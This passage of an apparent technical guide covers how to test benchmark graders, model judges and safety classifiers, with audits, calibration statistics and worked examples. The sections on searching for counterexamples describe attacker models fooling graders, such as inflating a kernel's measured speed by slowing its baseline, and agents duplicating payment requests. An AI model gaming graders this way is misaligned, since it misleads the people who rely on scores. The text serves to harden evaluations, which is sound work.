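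Yao and colleagues applied a similar check, TestJack, to 4,487 benchmark runs that had passed. A model lists the requirements in the instructions, looks for ones that the run may violate and writes tests for them. Each new test must pass on the reference and fail on the run. Another model then checks that the instructions require the behaviour. If a requirement is only implied and most models miss it, TestJack classifies the failure as a fault in the instructions instead of the run.

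| Benchmark | Passing runs | Judged wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |
| Total | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% |

In one SWE-bench Pro task, a music server had to find the image files for each album and save their locations in its database. A model's patch found the files but never created the database column for their locations. It passed because the only graded test checked that the program could find an image.

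Looking at actual runs made a large difference. On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues also tried SWE-ABS, which adds tests before anyone has seen a submission. Its tests rejected only about 10% of the runs that TestJack had judged wrong. Many mistakes depend on how a particular program works and are hard to anticipate from the task alone.

DeepSWE accounts for 80% of the runs judged wrong, and its rate is surprisingly high for a benchmark whose developers wrote its tests by hand to avoid such gaps. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from a later version of the benchmark and confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. The two audits used different runs and models, but different standards of proof probably explain much of the difference in rates. In Rajan's audit, 40% of the patches behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement. Two models both classified the same 47 patches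 as wrong, and a final, stricter model review confirmed the 12, classified 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan describes the 12 as a lower bound. Without human labels for a sample of these patches, it is hard to say where the true share lies between 0.9% and 43.5%.

### Fuzzing answer checkers

Simple programs can also search for counterexamples. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray used templates to generate outputs for testing checkers of maths answers, code and tool calls. A tool call is a structured message that a model sends to make another program do something, such as schedule a meeting. Ray wrote a buggy and a strict version of each checker. Any output that only the buggy version accepts is a likely counterexample.

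The buggy checkers accepted 83% of wrong maths answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs. These numbers don't show how common such faults are, because Ray put the bugs in deliberately and chose templates that target them. The experiment is more useful for showing which repairs matter. The buggy maths checker accepted the first number it found, so it passed 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28. Checking for contradictory answers made no further difference, and tightening the numerical tolerance eliminated the remaining 28.

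Ray also tried three existing checkers. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. All ten contained the right value but no marked final answer, so they are false accepts only if the task requires one. A checker built on the SymPy library accepted none of the 60.

The third, jsonschema, checks whether structured data has the required form. Its false-accept rate on 80 wrong tool calls was zero because it could not parse any of them. It would have rejected correct calls in the same format too, but the test did not show this because the set contained no correct calls. As with the maths checkers, a tester should count parsing failures separately from rejections and include correct outputs in the same format.

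### Changes that nobody asked for

An agent can complete a task correctly and still do something wrong, such as sending a payment request twice. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) looked for graders that ignore such side effects. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena has agents fill in forms in business software. Abrich read the graders' code, made small edits by hand to runs that were correct, and then ran each edited version. Before the grader ran, a separate check examined the stored data to establish what the edit had changed.

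For 48 AppWorld tasks, Abrich repeated the last action that changed any data. The grader accepted 39 of these runs, but in 33 of them a separate check could count no new change from the repeated action. In the other six, the database contained an extra payment request or a song queued twice. Without the separate check, counting all 39 as false accepts would have greatly overstated the problem.

WorkArena's grader checked for changes to fields outside the task, but loading the next page could erase its record of those changes. When the grader ran only once, after the form was submitted, it accepted all 36 edited runs that had filled in an extra field. Running it after every step caught some of these changes, but not all.

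By contrast, Abrich confirmed no false accepts among 261 runs with missing work or wrong values. The two graders checked that the requested change had happened, but didn't reliably check that nothing else had happened. These counts don't measure how often agents benefit from the gaps, because Abrich chose the edits after reading the code. Agents sometimes repeat an action on their own. Of 249 published AppWorld runs that created a payment request, 29 made the same request call twice, although all 29 runs failed.

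The repaired AppWorld tests require the exact number of new records. They rejected all six faulty runs and accepted the six correct ones. They also accepted 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed. One of those runs had started playing music that nobody asked for, which counting new records doesn't detect. Comparing the whole final state with the expected one would catch more side effects, but the grader would have to allow for timestamps and for tasks with several valid outcomes.

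### What it means when a search finds nothing

A failed search does not show that a grader has no counterexamples, because the result depends on the attacker, its budget and the information it can access.

Zhong and colleagues tested a version of their loop in which the attacker, Gemini 3 Flash, could not read the grader's code. On a KernelBench task, the attacker found no more successful attacks after two rounds, so the loop classified the grader as robust. Yet 61% of the attacks by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed the repaired grader, the same share as before any repair.

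The same attacker can find counterexamples on more tasks if it gets more attempts. Rajan's three runs with Sonnet 5.5 found counterexamples on 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks, but on 35 tasks in total, so each run missed at least six tasks that were vulnerable. Zhong and colleagues' loop stops after three failed attempts in a row. If the attempts are independent, the exact form of the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 63% on the success rate per attempt. More failed attempts would lower this bound, but it applies only to that attacker with that level of access.

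Access to the grader's code can matter most. After Zeng and colleagues' full loop, Opus 5 succeeded in 12.1% of attacks without seeing the code and 63.1% when it could see it. On another KernelBench task, Zhong and colleagues found a way to inflate a program's measured speed by slowing down the program it was compared with. Attackers that could read the code found this twice, but none of 49 attempts without the code did. By the same rule, those 49 failures put the success rate without the code below about 6%, even though the grader had the weakness.

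A tester can prepare for stronger models by giving today's attacker more access than the model under test will have. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues let Gemini 3 Flash read the code while it searched for weaknesses. Fixing those weaknesses cut the attack success rate of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could not read the code, from 39% to 17%. The fixes helped less against tricks devised by people, whose success rate fell from 50% to 39%.

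A search can find weaknesses that no repair to the grader can remove. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the task's container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so a grader that checks only the final state can't detect whether the agent overwrote the file first. The developer has to change the environment or drop the task.

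Anyone who searches for wrong answers that the grader accepts and finds none should report what the attacker was, how many attempts it made and what it could read. They should repeat the search when stronger models appear, because those models may be able to fool the grader even if its code hasn't changed.

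## Comparing a grader with human labels

A tester can estimate how often a grader errs on ordinary outputs by taking a random sample of them, having people label each one right or wrong, and comparing the grader's verdicts with those labels. A search for counterexamples can't measure this error rate. The comparison is especially important for model judges, which grade outputs such as essays and medical advice that a tester can't check by running them, as they could a program.

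### The procedure

1. Write down what counts as a right output, with examples.
2. Draw outputs at random from those the grader will score in use, covering every model and topic that matters.
3. Have at least two qualified people label each output without seeing the grader's verdict or each other's labels. Settle disagreements by a rule chosen beforehand.
4. Divide the labelled outputs at random into a tuning part and a held-out part. Keep answers to the same question together.
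5. Adjust the grader's prompt, rubric or threshold on the tuning part.
6. Run the finished grader once on the held-out part. Report its sensitivity and specificity, with the number of right and wrong outputs behind each.

Hiding the grader's verdict in step 3 can greatly change the result. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people who had graded at business schools scored answers to case studies before seeing the automated scores. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.54. After the human graders saw the automated scores, they rated 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. Both results can be true, since a case study allows more than one reasonable score. But a tester who had only asked people whether the automated scores were acceptable would have found almost nothing wrong with the grader.

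The grader can also influence the labels by choosing what the labeller sees. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) needed a grader to decide whether a title recommended by a language model exists in a catalogue. A labeller can't search 890,000 toys by hand, so the labelling form listed a few possible matches for each title. At first, the grader under test chose these matches. Whenever it had overlooked the right entry, the labeller didn't see that entry either, so the grader's sensitivity came out as exactly 1. Ravikumar discarded those labels and built the lists with a separate search.

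Testers sometimes label equal numbers of accepted and rejected outputs to get enough of each. This is fine if they weight the results afterwards. Suppose a grader accepts 9,000 of 10,000 outputs, and a tester labels 100 accepted and 100 rejected ones. The tester finds that 90 of the accepted outputs and 20 of the rejected ones are right. Without weighting, the grader's specificity is 80/90, or 89%. But each accepted output in the sample represents 90 outputs in the full set, and each rejected one represents only 10. In the full set, the grader accepts about 900 wrong outputs and rejects about 800, so its specificity is about 47%.

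The held-out labels give a fair estimate of the grader's accuracy only if nobody has used them to choose the grader. Suppose a tester scores 20 judge prompts on the same 100 held-out labels, and each prompt gives the right verdict 80% of the time. Chance typically moves each score by about 4 points, so if the prompts err independently, the best one will score about 87%, even though it is still right only 80% of the time. Prompts for the same model share many errors, which reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it. Rewriting the prompt after reading its held-out errors also inflates the score. Once the held-out labels have been used in either way, they are tuning data, and the tester needs new ones.

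### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Many papers report only percent agreement, the share of outputs on which the grader and a person give the same verdict. When nearly all outputs are right, percent agreement can be high even for a poor grader, as in this invented example.

| | Person labels it right | Person labels it wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Grader rejects | 6 | 4 | 10 |
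| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The grader and the person agree on 88 of the 100 outputs. The grader accepts 84 of the 90 correct outputs (93% sensitivity) but rejects only 4 of the 10 wrong ones (40% specificity).

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The person marks 90% of the outputs as right, and the grader accepts 90%. If they did so independently, both would accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of outputs and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. The observed agreement is 88%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

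In Ravikumar's data, a rule that accepted every title scored 0.78 on F1, a common measure that combines sensitivity with the share of accepted outputs that are right. A genuine matching rule scored 0.76. Kappa separated the two clearly, at 0 for the first rule and 0.51 for the second.

Kappa depends on the share of outputs that are right. A grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 has a kappa of 0.80 when half the outputs are right, but 0.43 when 95% are right. Its J is 0.8 in both cases. Comparing kappas from datasets with different shares of right outputs is therefore misleading. Kappa also doesn't show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient.

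High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025) that a judge with 90% agreement can score a model up to 10 points too high or too low. If it errs upward on one model and downward on another, it can misrank two models that are almost 20 points apart. In one demonstration, they used GPT-4's answers as the key to a multiple-choice exam, on which GPT-4 was 84% accurate. They then graded Claude Sonnet and two invented models that gave the same answers as Claude, except that some of its mistakes were corrected. Grading with GPT-4's key reversed the order of the three, because an invented model lost a point whenever it corrected a mistake that Claude shared with GPT-4.

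### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

If a tester knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct its scores by reversing the earlier formula for a model with a true success rate x:

observed rate = J · x + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting 1 − specificity from both sides and dividing by J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

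Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 60% of a model's outputs. The true share of correct outputs is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50%. If 50 of 100 outputs are correct, the judge accepts 45 of the correct ones and 15 of the incorrect ones, for a total of 60.

The corrected figure is uncertain because the tester has only estimated the sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues give a formula for this uncertainty. When the judge has graded a very large test set, the variance of the corrected rate x is approximately

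[(1 − x)² · specificity · (1 − specificity)/m₀ + x² · sensitivity · (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled outputs that are wrong and right. With 100 of each, the example gives (0.25 × 0.21/100 + 0.25 × 0.09/100)/0.36 = 0.0021. The standard error is the square root of this, 0.046, and the 95% interval is 1.96 times as wide on each side, or about 9 points. The true rate is therefore probably between 41% and 59%. Without the correction, the very large test set would make 60% look almost exact.

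Lee and colleagues recommend a slightly adjusted interval that works better with few labels. In simulations with a judge like this one, the adjusted 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the ordinary interval around the uncorrected score almost never did.

The correction fails when one of the error rates is estimated from very few labels. Ravikumar had only three labelled film titles that were missing from the catalogue. When he applied the correction to four models' rates of inventing films, three of the corrected rates were below zero.

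The correction also becomes unstable when J is small, because the formula divides by J. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) measured J values of 0.43 and 0.14 for two judges that compared answers from Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. At a J of 0.14, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of about seven points in the corrected rate.

#### Dividing the labels between right and wrong outputs

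The interval depends on m₀ and m₁ separately, so an equal split isn't always best. For a fairly accurate judge, Lee and colleagues find that the shortest interval comes from

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/observed rate − 1) · √[(1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)]

If a judge wrongly accepts 8% of wrong outputs and wrongly rejects 2% of right ones, the square root of the ratio of these error rates is 2. If the judge accepts 50% of all outputs, the tester should label twice as many wrong outputs as right ones. If it accepts 80%, the tester should label half as many wrong outputs as right ones. Mistakes on wrong outputs matter less in the second case because fewer outputs are wrong.

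A tester doesn't know which outputs are wrong until someone has labelled them. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten correct and ten wrong outputs to get rough error rates, then collecting the rest in the recommended proportions. Taking wrong outputs from a much weaker model would be easier, but that model's mistakes may also be easier for the judge to catch.

#### Whether to use the judge at all

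A tester with 200 labels could also ignore the judge and count how many of the labelled outputs are right. For the judge in the example, this count gives a more precise estimate than the Rogan–Gladen correction. The table assumes that the 200 outputs are a random sample from the test set, that half of them are right, and that the judge has graded a very large number of others.

| How the tester uses 200 labels | 95% interval |
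|---|---|
| Estimate the judge's error rates and apply the Rogan–Gladen correction | ± 9.0 points |
| Count the right outputs and ignore the judge | ± 6.9 points |
| Count the right outputs and adjust with the judge's verdicts | ± 5.5 points |

The last method is called prediction-powered inference. It starts from the share of labelled outputs that are right and adds

λ · (judge's acceptance rate on the test set − its acceptance rate on the labelled outputs)

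where the weight λ is larger for a better judge, and is 0.625 in this example. Suppose 52% of the labelled outputs are right, and the judge accepts 63% of them but only 60% of the test set. The labelled sample was probably a little better than average, so the estimate falls to 52 + 0.625 × (60 − 63), or about 50%.

The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise here because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not the share of outputs that are right. Leaving out that share is an advantage when the labelled outputs come from somewhere else, such as an older test set with easier questions. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the share of right outputs has changed, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not. Prediction-powered inference is generally biased in that situation.

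They also calculate that, if a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the correction to beat counting labels alone. Even then, whether it does depends on the model's true success rate. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

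### When several models share one calibration

Measuring a judge's error rates on one model's outputs and using them to correct every model's score avoids the expense of collecting human labels for each model, but it assumes that the judge errs equally often on all of them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the judge's error rates differ between models.

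Fiedler compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key replaced human labels, so Fiedler knew each model's true accuracy.

On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. But the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma.

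| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Judge's scores, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error much worse. When two models share error rates, the corrected difference is the uncorrected difference divided by J. Here that is −12.7/0.38, or about −33. The correction enlarged a difference that came mostly from the judge's bias, and the resulting interval wrongly excluded any lead for Gemma.

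Separate calibration removed the false confidence, but Gemma's J was 0.09, so the interval was too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with its own interval. A shared calibration is unsafe if that interval excludes zero, and may still be unsafe if it includes zero. On the maths questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, and the models' true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart. After correction with the shared calibration, Qwen still appeared to be ahead by 8.9 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 15.6. When two models are nearly equal, a small calibration error is enough to make one wrongly appear better.

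A grader's errors can also vary with what it is grading. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared its own grader's scores with those OpenAI had published for the same model on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The gap between the two graders differed by type of criterion, so subtracting the same amount from every score could not remove it.

### How many labels a judge can save

Prediction-powered inference got more out of 200 labels in the earlier example, but Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

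The proof has two steps. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. No unbiased method can make n labels worth more than n/(1 − ρ²) labels, however many outputs the judge grades. In the earlier example ρ² is 0.375, so 200 labels are worth at most 320. Dorner and colleagues then show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true labels at least 50% of the time but no more often than the model itself succeeds. In that case, n labels are worth at most n/(1 − 0.5) = 2n.

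The result depends on several assumptions:

- The true labels are binary.
- The tester draws outputs at random and wants an unbiased estimate of the model's average score.
- The method uses only the labels and verdicts, and doesn't model how the judge's errors depend on the question.
- Judging an output is about as hard as producing it, so that the judge's agreement rate is no higher than the model's success rate.

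The last assumption is the most likely to fail. A judge with a reference answer or a detailed rubric may easily recognise a mistake it could not have avoided itself. If a judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 20. The limit therefore matters most when an older model judges a newer one on open-ended work with little to compare it against.

In experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, the best possible gain was below 2 in almost every case and often much smaller, even for some judges that were better than the model they graded. The exception was strong models judging the far weaker LLaMA 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no raised the gain somewhat, but it stayed below 2 when the graded model was stronger than the judge.

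### When the human labels are wrong

All these calculations treat the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree or that a fixed rule settles their disagreements. But experts often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) studied 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians judged whether a chatbot's reply met a stated criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, mostly about borderline replies.

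Little of this disagreement came from a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 points. Missing context and ambiguous wording had a clearer effect, more than doubling the odds of disagreement. Testers can therefore prevent some disagreement by giving labellers the missing information. Most of the disagreement depended on the particular case, and Borgohain and Mariathas could not predict it from the text.

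Clear criteria don't guarantee agreement. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), pairs of physicians reviewed the criteria for a Japanese version of HealthBench and then applied them to a model's response. Both physicians approved 93.6% of the criteria as written, but they agreed on 75.6% of the verdicts when applying them, with a kappa of 0.51.

Labelling errors most distort a grader's measured accuracy on the rarer kind of output. Suppose 950 of 1,000 outputs are right, and people mistakenly label 2% of these, or 19, as wrong, while correctly labelling all 50 wrong outputs. A perfect grader will accept the 19, so it will appear to have accepted 19 of 69 wrong outputs, and its measured specificity will be 72% instead of 100%. The tester should therefore have someone re-examine every case where the grader and the label differ, along with a random sample of the cases where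 they match. Re-examining only the differences would correct label errors that lower the grader's score but miss cases where the grader and the label are both wrong.

The choice of expert can also change the conclusion. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), one clinician judged 52% of a set of 50 responses appropriate, and another judged 70% of the same set appropriate. The model judges were mostly more lenient than the human consensus, but the evidence for this was weaker when they were compared with the more lenient clinician. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a model judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Reporting the grader's results against each labeller separately shows these differences.

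Many studies have too few labellers to do this. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 13 of 49 studies used no human experts to validate their judges, and another 21 used one to four.

#### Faults that people overlook

Labellers can agree and still be wrong, because some faults are hard to notice by reading. Professional developers vetted every task in SWE-bench Verified, yet OpenAI's later audit found serious faults in most of the tasks it examined. The auditors could look at failed attempts at the tasks, which the original developers may not have had.

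People are also bad at some simple checks. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues asked nine people to grade a language model's outputs with the help of a tool that writes automatic checks. Several didn't trust their own grades on criteria such as word count, which a short program can check exactly. The tester should use a program for such criteria and save the labellers' time for questions that need judgement.

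#### Criteria that change during labelling

Shankar and colleagues also observed what they called criteria drift, in which people changed their criteria as they graded. The outputs being graded came from a task of extracting the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

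Other criteria were ambiguous. All nine participants wanted no hashtags in the results. One meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. One participant said of such choices, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

People can't fully write down their criteria before they have seen some outputs, which is a problem for step 1 of the procedure. Early and late labels could also follow different rules. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades.

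The later criteria may not always be better. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar changes among experts and ordinary users, but raises the question of whether people were refining their criteria or just reacting to the particular outputs in front of them. If they were just reacting, the new criteria may not suit the next set of outputs.

Labellers can refine the criteria while working on the tuning part by discussing its outputs, revising the instructions and relabelling the earliest outputs. They should finalize the instructions before labelling the held-out part. If the held-out outputs expose another gap in the criteria, the tester can record it for the next version instead of changing the instructions partway through.

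### Judges compared with experts

Experts disagree with each other, so a grader's agreement with them means little by itself. It helps to also report how well the experts agree with one another on the same outputs.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests models on professional work such as reports and presentations. Experts in each occupation compared two or more pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, and OpenAI trained a model to make the same comparisons. *MKA* (2026) also covers professional tasks, but its judge and three experts gave pass or fail verdicts on individual rubric items. *MeditronFO* tested Gemma-4-31B as a judge against the physicians' labels from HealthBench. It scored the judge by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria.

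| Judge | Measure | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Agreement | 66% | 71% |
| *MKA* | Agreement | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| *MeditronFO* | Macro F1 | 0.698 | 0.672 |

*MKA* reports that its judge reaches 96.4% of human agreement. The judge disagreed with an expert on 3.8% of verdicts, about 19 times the 0.2% on which two experts disagreed. By this measure, the *GDPval* judge is a closer substitute for an expert, even though its agreement rate is far lower. It disagreed with experts 34% of the time, and experts disagreed with each other 29% of the time. The *MKA* judge is still good, with a kappa of 0.91. Its rubric items probably leave little room for interpretation, which makes agreement easier for both the judge and the experts.

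In *MeditronFO*, the judge matched individual physicians slightly better than they matched each other, but this does not mean that its medical judgement is better. The design of some comparisons also favours the judge. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, compared its judges with the average of two experts' ratings. Averaging removes some of each expert's individual variation, so a judge can agree with the average more closely than the experts agree with each other, without being better than either.

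*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a fairer design. Three senior physicians labelled the same responses without seeing the grader's verdicts or each other's. The study compared each physician's labels with the other two physicians' shared judgement, and a fourth physician settled any disagreement between those two. The study also set an explicit standard for accepting the grader, based on the range of the physicians' own scores.

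A judge may distort a benchmark even if it agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other. Suppose two experts disagree on 10% of outputs, and each is the more lenient one half the time. Their average scores will be the same. If a judge also disagrees with an expert on 10% of outputs but is always more lenient, its average will be 10 points higher.

### Rare errors and unfamiliar outputs

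A rare grading error can easily go undetected in a comparison with a few hundred human labels. If one output in a thousand has a fault that the grader misjudges, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no such output. The grader could still make that error about a thousand times in a million outputs.

A successful model also produces few wrong outputs, so even a large random sample may give only a rough estimate of specificity.

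Testers also learn little from the sample about outputs unlike those in it. With the same task and instructions, Ravikumar's chosen judge made errors on 2.3% of the films, 7.5% of the local businesses and 21.8% of the toys. A tester who had labelled only films would have underestimated its error rate on the other two.

To learn how a grader handles a new topic or model, the tester can hold out a whole topic or all the outputs of one model, tune the grader on the rest, and measure it on the held-out outputs. A random held-out part can't show this, because it comes from the same sample as the tuning part. When a new model arrives, the tester should also label some of its outputs, since it may make kinds of mistakes that no earlier model made.

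## Checking safety classifiers

A safety classifier can screen a chatbot's replies, users' requests or social media posts. Checking one differs from checking a maths or code grader because what counts as harmful depends on a policy, harmful messages are usually rare, and people may try to avoid detection.

A safety classifier can pass a harmful message (missed harm, or a false accept) or flag a harmless one (a false alarm, or a false reject). The terms "missed harm" and "false alarm" are clearer than terms that use "positive", which is ambiguous in safety work. Classifiers can differ greatly in which error they make. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones.

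### Harm depends on a policy

A message can be harmful under one policy and harmless under another. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) includes a criterion under which content is unsafe only if it gives usable details of a harmful procedure. Under that criterion, asking for those details is harmless, so flagging the request is a false alarm, even though it would be correct under many real policies. The tester therefore has to label the examples under the policy that the classifier will enforce.

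Some classifiers come with their own policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. About 1,000 came from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, and the labellers judged none of these harmful. Llama Guard 4 flagged 15% of them under its built-in list of harms, but 4% when given Bluesky's policy.

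Even a detailed policy doesn't settle every case. The labellers agreed well overall, with a kappa of 0.81. But when two of the researchers reviewed posts on which two models had disagreed and each chose the better decision, their kappa was only 0.27.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves, are a hard case for written policies. The policy for Google's ShieldGemma classifier prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group, so it could support either verdict. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared how nine moderation systems and language models judged 300 posts containing slurs with how people from the communities concerned judged them. None of the nine reliably agreed with the community members. A tester who had recruited labellers from outside those communities might not have noticed the disagreement.

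### When harm is rare

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones, and 1 message in 10,000 is harmful. The table shows what to expect from a million messages.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Passed | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are right, or about 0.9%. This share is the classifier's precision. If h is the share of messages that are harmful,

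precision = h · catch rate / [h · catch rate + (1 − h) · false-alarm rate]

A balanced exemplar set hides the problem. On 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, the same classifier would flag 950 harmful ones and 10 harmless ones, for a precision of 99%. For half its flags to be right in real traffic, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 1 in 10,500. Showing that the rate is this low would take about 32,000 randomly chosen harmless messages with no false alarms, by the rule of three.

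Majumdar and colleagues' results show the same effect in a real classifier, Llama Guard 4. Among posts that Bluesky had already moderated, 84% were harmful, and 93% of the classifier's flags were right. Among random posts, 2.7% were harmful, and 9% of its flags were right. A higher false alarm rate doesn't explain the drop, since their figures imply that the classifier flagged about 20% of the harmless posts in the first set and about 11% in the second.

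The formula also forecasts precision well. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a detector whose precision averaged 95.5% on two collections where most items were targets. In a third collection, where 10.5% were targets, the formula predicted a precision of 17.7%, and the measured value was 18.3%.

A tester can estimate precision by labelling a random sample of the messages that the classifier flags in real traffic. Measuring missed harm takes much more labelling. In the example, only 5 of the 989,906 messages that passed are harmful, so people would have to read about 200,000 of them to find one. Testers therefore usually collect or write harmful examples.

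Testers can also label mostly messages with high harm scores, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that about half of hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. The other half scored lower, so testers still need to label some lower-scoring messages.

Whether low precision matters depends on what happens to a flagged message. If the platform deletes it automatically, more than 99% of the deletions in the example are mistakes. If people review flagged messages, they read about 10,000 messages instead of a million and still see 95 of the 100 harmful ones. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* found its classifiers unsuitable for fully automatic moderation but useful for deciding which tweets people should review.

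The rarity of harm can also change which classifier is best. Hu compares them by their expected cost per message, counting a false alarm as 1 and missed harm as c:

cost = (1 − h) · false-alarm rate + h · c · missed-harm rate

In Hu's balanced test, Gemma-2-9B was 83% accurate. It flagged 27.2% of harmless messages and missed 7.5% of harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B was 68% accurate, flagging 9.8% of harmless messages and missing 54.1% of harmful ones. If 1% of messages are harmful, OLMo is still the better choice unless missing a harmful message is at least 37 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, it would have to be about 3,700 times as bad.

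These calculations assume that the error rates measured on the exemplars also hold in real traffic. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) warns that the false-alarm rate may be higher on harmless cases chosen to be difficult than on ordinary ones. It recommends measuring the rate on harmless traffic from the deployment and reporting precision for a range of plausible values of h.

### Functional test suites

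Deliberately difficult cases help reveal which mistakes a classifier makes. A functional test suite groups short examples by the ability they test, and pairs clear violations with harmless text that resembles them. For example, a suite might pair an insult with a sentence that quotes the insult to condemn it. A classifier that reacts only to the insulting words will treat both the same.

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) introduced this method for hate speech on a large scale. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people from organisations that deal with online hate, which gave them 59 abilities to test. They kept 29 and left out those without a widely accepted right answer, such as recognising whether a joke is hateful. Eighteen of the 29 tests contain hateful cases, and 11 contain harmless near-misses.

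Most cases come from templates such as "I hate [group]", filled in with each of seven groups. Five trained annotators labelled each case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, Röttger and colleagues removed the case and all other cases from the same template. This left 3,728 cases.

The classifiers they tested included Perspective, a widely used moderation service from Google's Jigsaw unit. The table shows its December 2020 results on some of the harmless cases.

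| Harmless near-miss | Example | Correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
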